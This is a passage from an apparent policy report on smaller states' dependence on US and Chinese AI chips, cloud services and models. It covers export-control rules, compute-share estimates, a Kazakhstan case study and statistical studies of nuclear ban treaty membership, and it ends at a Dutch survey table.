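TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

AI chips mostly perform multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An Nvidia H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. If a chip's TPP varies with the length of the numbers, the highest value counts. *Aggregate TPP* is the sum over all the chips in a group.

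A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100s. The countries are Macau and the 22 members of Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese.

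WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and a rough calculation supports this. Chips totalling 12 million TPP can perform at most about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control model weights, would take more than four years. The threshold therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model, and presumably a lot of ordinary commercial use.

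Splitting work between sites does not avoid the restriction, because the count covers linked data centres that share workloads. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either if the intermediary trains or supplies models for a restricted company. A foreign data centre that cannot or will not tell its supplier enough about its customers raises a red flag, and unless the supplier resolves it, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. The one notable exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops.

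#### Chips already installed

The rule also applies to chips exported long ago. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that took no part in importing them. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, and applying by then is not enough, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions".

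An operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to obey BIS, so BIS does not need a technical means of switching chips off. But if Denmark signed a treaty, this part of the rule would not affect a Danish hospital that had joined no Chinese venture. To use it against members of a coalition, Washington would have to write a new end-use control or put the members in a group with China and Iran.

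#### Five countries and the Emirates

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. BIS describes these countries as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to National Law Review, BIS reviews applications case by case and considers the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. This is probably the passage in the rule that would most easily let an official count treaty membership against a buyer, because it again lists foreign policy and doesn't limit which foreign policy concerns matter.

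The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Brazil can therefore have plenty of computing without licences as long as American companies own the machines. In the earlier model, this raises V, because more of the country's computing comes from American companies, and lowers s, because fewer chips belong to Brazilians who could keep using them. The United States may restrict this access too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has recently spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though without a clear policy so far.

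The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than Malaysia. Most transfers there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and none is needed if the recipient and all the users are on a list of pre-approved entities, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A separate rule of July 2026 gave the country this favourable status, though its data centres are still subject to the limits on serving Chinese customers. Both countries host large data centres that worry American officials concerned about China, and BIS could change the difference in their treatment by rewriting a few lines of regulation.

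#### Adding a country

With the five additions, exports of advanced chips to about 45 countries need a licence regardless of the user. Germany, Japan and Finland are not currently among them, so an official who wanted to delay chips for a German research centre would first have to create a licence requirement.

Designating more countries would not take long. The Secretary of Commerce can do it after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Congress does not have to agree. BIS released the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday. Public comments were to follow over the next 60 days. Shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period, and data centres already serving restricted customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

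The main legal obstacle is the rule's stated reason for designating countries, which is that chips are likely to leak from them. A government that designated Finland three weeks after it signed a treaty would have to claim that Finland had a smuggling problem. It might do so anyway, but allies would notice, and the claim would be awkward in any court case that got past the statute's barriers. The Tech Portal says an earlier press report had Norway and South Africa on the list. Norway and Finland launched the September call for control of frontier models, but the rule's published concern is diversion, and the leaked list is not evidence that Norway was included because of the call.

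BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American export control system and sanctions on the companies involved. The rule thus openly threatens states, as well as buyers, over weak enforcement against China. If a coalition required its members to keep their data centre records confidential, or to give Chinese inspectors access to them, Washington could accuse a member of tolerating evasion without objecting to the treaty itself.

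BIS's announcement, BIS (2026), describes the November rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. An agency concerned only with technical risk might resist using chip licences to settle a diplomatic quarrel, but the November rule suggests that it might not be able to.

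### Rented computing and hosted models

US authority to restrict computing services is less settled than its authority to restrict hardware. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote use. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule.

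BIS also argues that part of the restriction is old. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that since late 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever those companies operate. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half its capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. Whether or not they survive, a government planning around American rules should be wary of relying on present guidance, because officials may read the same words differently in three years.

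The stronger American power over an ordinary cloud customer, such as a ministry in a treaty state, comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad and then forbid Americans to deal with named foreigners. Such an order can take effect the same day. President Trump used this power in 2025 to sanction officials of the International Criminal Court, so there is a precedent for using it in a dispute about a treaty body. Using it against an entire allied government for signing a treaty would be a far larger step, but American courts have seldom questioned a president's judgement that an emergency exists.

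The November rule deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on closed model weights, but that did not necessarily make models easier to export. In June 2026 an order under export controls had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, so officials evidently did not need a permanent licensing system for weights to restrict access. Access to a hosted model is also the fastest kind to end, because there is no shipment to stop and no foreign operator to persuade.

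### Offers that the government can withhold

Some access to AI starts with an offer, and the law on such offers gives smaller states almost no protection. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries or regions they want to sell to. Commerce selects packages in consultation with other departments, and the selected packages can receive government loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. The program's declared aims are to extend American leadership and to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

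No country has a right to a package, so the Commerce Department could leave out members of a coalition without finding that they had broken any rule or explaining its decision. The order does not make political loyalty a criterion, but officials choose among proposals partly by destination. Packages must still comply with export controls, so one that Commerce approved for Brazil would also need chip licences unless an American company owned the equipment.

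A state that missed out on this finance would feel the effects gradually. It would pay commercial interest rates and wait longer for data centres, but its existing services would continue. Cancelling finance for a half-built project would do more harm, though the lender would have to honour contracts and compensate American suppliers.

### China's powers

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gives its government comparable powers. Officials can require licences for goods, technologies and services that bear on China's national security and interests, ban exports to a particular country, company or person, and put temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. When they review an application, they consider China's security and interests, the destination and the end user, among other things. The law doesn't define "interests", so Chinese officials could treat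 a treaty as affecting China's interests at least as easily as US officials could treat it as a foreign policy matter.

Another article lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls in ways that harm Chinese security or interests. A coalition might provoke such measures if, for instance, its members agreed not to sell chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty. China would then have legal grounds to retaliate, at least under its own law, whether or not it objected to limits on AI.

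China can also act quickly. New controls can take effect on the day they are announced, as those on seven rare-earth elements did in April 2025, though licence reviews may take up to 45 working days. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, similar to the United States' requirements for foreign-made chips. It suspended them that November for a year. Makers of chips and chip-making equipment use rare earths, so a smaller state could lose access to hardware through Chinese controls even if it bought all its chips from American companies.

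China can restrict software exports through a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue. The change took effect at once and gave the Chinese government a say in the sale. The government could add the training methods or weights of advanced models in the same way, and press reports have described plans to limit foreign access to Chinese models.

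Such limits would matter most to countries that hope to replace American models with Chinese ones. Beijing could close hosted services to foreigners immediately and stop companies from publishing the weights of new models. It could not recall weights already downloaded abroad, though those copies would gradually become outdated.

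## What measurements show about smaller states' dependence

The harm these legal powers could do to a country depends on what it gets from American or Chinese suppliers and how long it could manage without them. A country can "have" compute because the chips are on its territory, because one of its companies owns them, or because one of its companies designed them. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto University, treats these as separate questions, and the answers often differ. Britain, for example, hosts a lot of computing capacity, but foreign cloud providers own and operate most of it, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. They run it through a control plane, the software that starts, stops and assigns the machines.

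### Where the chips are

The newest estimate of where AI computing power is located is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a web page by the research group Epoch AI. Using customs records and figures for domestic chip production, Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share rose from between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

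ECFR's figure of around 90% for the two leaders together is higher, probably because it is based on a different kind of count. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that about 75% of their computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Such a list includes the large machines that owners announce or journalists discover, but it misses many smaller ones, and Chinese owners publish little. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on large clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

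Customs records cover small buyers too, but they become inaccurate when a shipment moves on to another country. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Relying on the Malaysian records would place about $3 billion of servers in Malaysia rather than China.

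Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins mapped where the big public clouds offer advanced chips to customers, and a later Oxford study applied their method to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. Only 33 countries had cloud data centres with AI chips, and 24 had chips suitable for training advanced models, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian report. South America and Africa had a handful of sites each (ITPro, *So much for data sovereignty*). The method shows where customers can rent chips, but it counts a site with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, and it leaves out governments' own supercomputers.

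None of these counts shows who uses the machines. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reported an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that about 24% of China's compute would come from remote access to foreign data centres by the end of 2026. The institute called such use hard to measure because cloud providers rarely name their customers. Smaller states have the same problem when they try to assess their own position. A large data centre in Johor adds to Malaysia's total, but Malaysian hospitals may get little use from it.

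### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips, because the five companies also run data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It uses simulations to put a range around each figure. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, own very little by this measure. The data leave out smuggled chips and group all Chinese buyers together.

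The main gap in the data on smaller states is a category called "Other", which contains a significant minority of the world's compute. A Danish research centre or a Kazakh ministry would be counted there, along with thousands of companies, so the data cannot show what share of a country's computing belongs to its own institutions. That share matters when a supplier leaves, because only the chips a country owns keep working.

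A country with older chips is worse off than Epoch's standard count of compute suggests. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when a model serves many users with long documents. By Epoch's index for that kind of work, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity in mid-2026, compared with 50% by peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report.

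### Whose designs they are

Almost every country depends on American chip designs. More than 95% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, come from American companies, Mreža reports, and only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic makers in their data centres. A French company that owns its machines and keeps them in Lyon would still buy the next generation from Nvidia or AMD.

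Huawei is the obvious alternative, and it has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. That would not replace American supply for a coalition of thirty states, particularly as Chinese developers want the same chips. A few thousand chips might meet the most urgent needs of a single country of ten million people, though, if Beijing were willing to sell them.

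### How far behind a cut-off state would be

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database. A state that lost access to hosted American models would probably turn to open-weight ones. Researchers measure the quality of open-weight models by their lag, the time they take to match a closed model's score. Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December.

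Chinese frontier models trail American ones by about 6.5 months, although the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power for training, according to Institute for Progress findings reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute attributes the narrow gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is right, some of the quality of Chinese open-weight models comes from American models, and tighter American control over hosted access could lengthen the lag even for countries that never used an American model directly.

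Suppose a supplier cuts a state off in January, and the lag is six months. Its ministries could switch to a model about as good as the best one available the previous July. After the first weeks of reinstalling software, officials who use it to summarise documents or answer routine letters might barely notice the difference. The lag matters more in defending a power grid against hackers, who may use the newest models. For cyber defence, the real lag may also be longer than public releases suggest, because developers sometimes keep their strongest cyber models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

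Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier describe the best open-weight model, but many institutions run older ones. A ministry still using a model it installed in 2024 is two years behind, even if Epoch's index shows a shorter lag.

The fallback needs chips, and a state that can no longer buy them has to rely on those it already owns. World AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace continued and the state bought nothing, its share of world compute would fall to 38% of its original level after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three, even if none of its chips failed.

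In absolute terms, the same machines would become more useful. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about every eight months. A year later, the state could therefore use the same hardware to train a model that would earlier have needed about 2.8 times as much compute. But the leading developers get the same improvement and also add hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010.

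How heavy this loss is depends on what the state wants AI for. A state that wants a model to read tax forms will be better off each year even under an embargo, but the relative decline matters more to one that hopes to sell AI services abroad or match a hostile neighbour's drones. A coalition that limited frontier training would shrink the gap, but only if the leading states joined.

### What the leaders need from smaller states

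Some smaller states supply things that the leaders would struggle to replace, above all TSMC's chips and ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) notes that South Korea's Samsung is one of the few companies besides TSMC that run the most advanced plants. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea sold more than half of it in 2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron sold roughly a fifth each.

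| Product | Main smaller-state supplier | Main limit on its use as counter-leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands, 100% | Machines contain American parts, and installed ones keep running |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan, nearly all AI chips | Taiwan relies on American arms, and on sales to American firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about four fifths in 2025 | Micron is American and could expand over several years |
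| Server assembly | Taiwan and Mexico, about 70% of American imports | Assembly can move to another country |

A country's high share of a market can overstate its power, as trade in servers and other computer equipment shows. Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. China supplied 60.4% of American purchases of computer equipment in 2017 but only 2% in early 2026. The United States therefore replaced its largest supplier in under a decade, though it would need much longer to build an equivalent of ASML.

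The owner of a plant and the government of the country where it stands may also want different things. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies hold and which ones take place on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four take place in Vietnam, including the packaging and testing of chips. Vietnam could close a foreign-owned plant, but the owner would then move, and Switzerland has little legal power over a Swiss company's factory in Asia. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

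China has the strongest position in critical minerals, refining around 90% of the world's rare earths. Smaller states mine a great deal, but their mines give them less leverage if the ore has to go to China for processing.

Counter-leverage also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped delivering lithography machines, TSMC would keep printing chips with the ones it has, and the shortage would build up over a year or more. A Dutch threat would still be credible enough to make Washington hesitate, since chip makers plan their factories years ahead. A Dutch cutoff might hurt China more, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. However, American controls already stop many of the sales that the Netherlands or South Korea could threaten to withhold.

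The states that could withhold the most are also among those that depend most on the United States for their defence. Taiwan, for example, is very unlikely to stop supplying Nvidia to protect its membership of an AI treaty. In the model, counter-leverage lowers q, the chance that the leading state carries out its threat, for perhaps half a dozen rich countries. It barely lowers q for the other 180 or so, unless they are in a coalition with rich members that are willing to use their leverage to protect them.

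### Kazakhstan, layer by layer

World shares show little about any one country's dependence, so a government would need to audit its own suppliers. Kazakhstan is a good case because it buys from both the United States and China and has joined both of their AI frameworks, Pax Silica and WAICO. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI, lists who supplies what. The table applies three questions to that list, assuming an American cutoff for the first four rows and a Chinese one for the last.

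| Layer | Would stop at once | Would decay | Would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two national supercomputers with Nvidia H200 chips | New chips and vendor support | Speed relative to newer machines, and the number of working parts | Computing on the installed chips |
| Planned site for 100,000 GPUs at Ekibastuz | Chips not yet delivered | The value of buildings that stand half empty | The local power supply |
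| KazLLM and Sherkala, language models built on Meta's weights | Nothing | Quality relative to newer models | Use and further training of existing copies |
| Google Cloud node in Astana, once it opens | All services that run on it | Projects designed around Google's tools | Data that customers have copied elsewhere |
| Chinese network and data equipment | New orders and remote support | Security updates and spare parts | Installed networks, for some years |

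The supercomputers are the clearest evidence of dependence, because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could finish the first one. In January 2025, The Astana Times' *AI Could Enhance Kazakhstan's Global Competitiveness, Yet Challenges Remain* reported that the country needed extra authorisation for certain chips. An official who wanted to put pressure on Kazakhstan could therefore slow an existing procedure.

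Once installed, the H200s are fairly safe, but they would become outdated quickly. In Epoch's model, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips can serve eight times as many AI-agent requests as an H200, although the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed in a test with an actual AI model.

Most of Kazakhstan's planned computing capacity is at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June 2026, the AI ministry and the state telecom company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. The plan calls for $10 billion of investment, and the minister wants to commission 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. A cutoff before the chips arrive would hurt Kazakhstan far more than one that stopped spare parts for its existing machines, but the loss would be of machines it had not yet received. If Firebird ends up operating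 the finished site, Washington could also close it after delivery by ordering the company to shut it down, and the row would then look more like the one for Google.

The language models are the least vulnerable layer, because Kazakh researchers already have copies of Meta's weights. KazLLM has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can run the model with memory left over, and the national supercomputers could serve it to many offices at once. But KazLLM and Sherkala are both built on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, so they are already well behind the best open-weight models. The developers could rebuild them on a newer model, perhaps a Chinese one.

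Google has agreed to run the cloud node, but the country does not depend on it yet. If ministries move their work there, it will become the layer that can be cut off fastest, so backups are cheapest to arrange before the node opens.

China supplies parts of several layers, though RUSI finds their full extent harder to trace. A detailed study by CAPS Unlock (2026) describes agreements between Kazakhtelecom and Chinese companies such as Huawei, and a significant Chinese share of the market for consumer and business electronics. The Chinese suppliers would be difficult to replace. American and European suppliers face a small market, high compliance costs, language barriers and competitors they cannot match on price, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia’s Technology Stack*. Kazakhtelecom is also the partner in the Firebird project, so either the American or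 the Chinese side could make its supplies conditional on the company dropping the other's. Neither is known to have done so.

Kazakhstan has some counter-leverage, though much of it is still potential. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* advertises "significant potential in critical minerals", energy and a position between Europe and Asia, and says the country wants to process minerals as well as mine them. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reports that Washington regards Kazakhstan as a potential supplier of minerals for semiconductors. This gives the United States a reason to stay on good terms, but no American chip maker would have to stop production immediately if Kazakhstan withdrew its offer. Uranium gives Kazakhstan leverage now, because it mines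 around 40% of the world's supply and American utilities need imported fuel for their reactors, some of which power data centres.

The list covers mainly public projects. A full audit would add the hosted models and foreign clouds that Kazakh banks, oil companies and civil servants use over the internet. These would probably be the biggest losses in the first week of a cutoff, but governments rarely collect data on their use. Liu and Turobov compared countries' positions in the supply chain with 117 policy documents and found that the documents tend to mention finished things, such as language models and investments, and leave out materials, packaging, services and networking hardware. Because of these gaps, a government can be surprised by how dependent it is.

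### From quantities to losses

A cabinet can learn from an audit that its country would lose 100,000 planned chips, but not how much that loss matters compared with the treaty. The benefit to Kazakhstan could be much larger than the $10 billion investment if an AI industry grows up around the site, or close to nothing if the data centre mostly serves foreign customers and employs a few hundred people.

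Chip counts also don't measure what Kazakhstan's government wants from AI. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and RUSI describes AI as a hoped-for export industry as well as a tool for running the state. President Tokayev declared 2026 the year of digitalisation and AI, so he may also value the Ekibastuz site for reputational reasons. Another government with the same machines and contracts might give them up for a treaty it thought would prevent a catastrophe.

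Spending on backups would be better evidence of a government's priorities than its speeches are. A ministry that pays for a second cloud supplier or keeps spare chips in storage shows that it thinks protection against losing access is worth at least that much. But few governments publish such spending, and a state that buys no backup may be indifferent to the risk, unable to afford protection, or confident that its supplier would never cut it off.

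## Statistical studies and surveys of the nuclear ban and the International Criminal Court

Governments have already had to decide whether to join two treaties that the United States opposed, the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Researchers have compared the states that joined the TPNW with those that stayed out, analysed what diplomats said at its meetings, and surveyed voters and officials in allied countries. Their results can be used to test the claim that alliance ties kept states out of the TPNW, although these tests are weaker than they first appear.

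### Who joined the nuclear ban

Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, sorted all 197 states that can join international treaties by what they had done about the TPNW by February 2023. He also identified the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the 35 under a nuclear umbrella, meaning a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed state. The United States covers NATO's non-nuclear members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Russia covers its partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, such as Belarus and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan was the only one of these 44 states that had taken any step towards joining, which, together with Mathy's totals, gives this breakdown:

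| Group of states | Ratified | Signed only | Only voted for the text in 2017 | No action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Under a nuclear umbrella | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 35 |
| All others | 67 | 27 | 40 | 19 | 153 |

About 61% of states with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear umbrella had signed or ratified the nuclear ban, compared with 3% of those under an umbrella. But 59 of the 102 states that had neither signed nor ratified it had no umbrella and no nuclear weapons, so alliances cannot explain most of the absences.

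Some of those 59 may have been under pressure that never became public. When 97 states had signed or joined the treaty, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* listed 42 others that had not signed but had supported it in their most recent General Assembly vote on it. A state might support the treaty when voting for it carried no penalty, but not sign it, because it had been privately warned or because its small foreign ministry had a long list of unsigned treaties.

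### Regional pressure and the umbrella

Mathy studied when pressure from neighbouring states leads a government to join. He used *qualitative comparative analysis*, which looks for combinations of conditions that reliably go with an outcome. A regression usually estimates each condition's average effect, but this method can identify conditions that matter only when others are present.

Mathy chose four conditions. The first, regional pressure, is the share of the other states in a state's regional group (one of 14) that had signed or joined before the treaty entered into force. The second, domestic campaigning, means that the country has at least one partner organisation of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which led the push for the ban. The third is membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a region such as Latin America or Africa where a treaty bans nuclear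 weapons. The fourth is an expected loss of security, which he assigned to every state that has nuclear weapons or is under a nuclear umbrella.

Each state gets a score between 0 and 1 for each condition. It also gets one for the outcome: 1 if it ratified, 0.67 if it signed, 0.33 if it only voted for the text, and 0 if it did nothing. Its score for a combination is the lowest of its scores on the parts. Two numbers then describe how well a combination fits:

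consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

coverage = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is state i's score for the combination and *yᵢ* its score for the outcome. Consistency is 1 if no state scores lower on the outcome than on the combination. Coverage is the share of the total outcome score that the combination accounts for.

Jamaica, Argentina and Singapore illustrate how consistency is calculated for the combination of strong regional pressure, membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone and no nuclear umbrella. Nine of Jamaica's 12 partners in the Caribbean Community signed, so it scores 0.67 for pressure and 0.67 for the combination. Jamaica joined, so its outcome is 1. Argentina scores 1 for the combination but only 0.33 for the outcome, because it voted for the text but did not sign it. Singapore scores 0.67 for the combination and 0 for the outcome. For these three countries alone, consistency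 would be (0.67 + 0.33 + 0) / (0.67 + 1 + 0.67), or about 0.43, which is a poor fit.

Mathy picked out Argentina and Singapore as exceptions, but this combination fits much better across all 83 states that have it, 70 of which signed or ratified (consistency 0.85, coverage 0.60). Campaigning made no difference. Chile had two ICAN partners and Ecuador had none, and both joined. Having a nuclear umbrella or a national arsenal was nearly enough by itself to keep a state out (consistency 0.98, or 43 of 44 states).

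A logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of ratifying, gave similar results. Regional pressure and zone membership raised the odds, having a nuclear umbrella or nuclear weapons lowered them, and all three effects were statistically significant. The effect of campaigning was not significant, which may be because campaigners concentrate on the hardest cases. Well over 400 of ICAN's 650 partners are in the United States or countries allied with it. The estimate for umbrellas and nuclear weapons rests on very little variation, since Kazakhstan was the only one of those 44 states to ratify. If it hadn't, the regression could not have produced a finite estimate for this effect.

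Mathy concludes that regional pressure works only on states that already belong to a zone and do not expect joining to weaken their security. The pattern is real, but his explanation calls for caution because he infers pressure from the neighbours' own signatures. Countries in one region tend to share a history and an outlook, so they would sign in clusters even if none of them pressured another.

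The claim that security concerns override regional pressure also depends on very few countries, since most allied states have allied neighbours and so face little pressure. One of Mathy's combinations includes strong regional pressure, active campaigners and an expected loss of security, but it contains only China, Japan and South Korea, and China has its own nuclear arsenal.

For this report's question, the biggest problem is that the security condition records only whether a state has a nuclear umbrella, not what its government believes about the umbrella or whether anyone threatened to take it away. The condition also depends on which states count as protected. The Philippines and New Zealand both signed defence treaties with the United States in 1951 and both joined the TPNW, but Mathy's list of umbrella states omits them. If they were included, 43 of 46 protected or nuclear-armed states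 would have stayed out, and consistency would fall from 0.98 to 0.93. Allies would still be far less likely to join than other states, but joining would no longer look almost impossible for them.

### What delegates say at the treaty's meetings

Signatures are a coarse measure, because a state either signs or doesn't. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* (2024) places speakers on a scale according to the words they used in 130 statements from the nuclear ban treaty's first two meetings, in Vienna in June 2022 and New York in late 2023.

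They used an algorithm called Wordfish, which assumes that the expected number of times speaker i uses word j is

exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

In this formula, *αᵢ* adjusts for the length of the statement, *ψⱼ* adjusts for how common the word is, and *βⱼ* measures how strongly the word separates one kind of speaker from another. *θᵢ* is the speaker's position. The algorithm estimates all four by finding the values that best fit the word counts. Everyone said "treaty", so that word has a high *ψ* and a *β* near zero. The scale has no preset meaning, so the researchers have to work out afterwards what it measures from the words at each end.

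Words about the survival of the planet and the Latin American zone were at one end of the scale, and "Russia", "verification" and "strategic" were at the other. The researchers interpreted the scale as running from a humanitarian view of disarmament to one centred on security. Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cuba were at the humanitarian end. The Netherlands, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which all attended as observers without joining, were at the security end. One odd result was that "remediation", which means repairing the damage from nuclear tests, landed on the security side, mostly because Germany talked about it so much.

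The researchers then ran regressions on the 2022 positions of fewer than fifty states. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones leaned towards the humanitarian end. The effect was strongest in Latin America and weaker in Africa, the two regions whose zones have standing organisations. Closeness to the United States, measured by how often a state voted with it at the UN, had no significant effect.

That last result is only weak evidence against the idea that American pressure matters. Nearly all of the treaty's firmest opponents stayed away, so the sample consists of states that were willing to attend. If pressure worked, many of the states it worked on would be missing. Agreement in UN votes is also a poor measure of how much a state depends on American protection, and an even poorer one of whether Washington threatened it. The effect of zones is more convincing, although the regressions can't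 fully separate the Latin American zone from everything else that Latin American countries have in common.

### Voters and officials in allied countries

The Netherlands is a good place to survey the public of an allied country about what it would accept, and on what terms. It was the only NATO member to take part in the TPNW negotiations, which it joined after its parliament insisted and despite pressure from other allies not to. It was also the only participant to vote against the final text, because the government thought the treaty was incompatible with NATO membership, had weak verification and could harm the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States is widely understood to store nuclear bombs in the Netherlands, though the Dutch government doesn't confirm this.

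In September 2020 the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults whether they agreed with each of five positions. Respondents could agree with several, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Position on joining the TPNW | Agreed |
|---|---|
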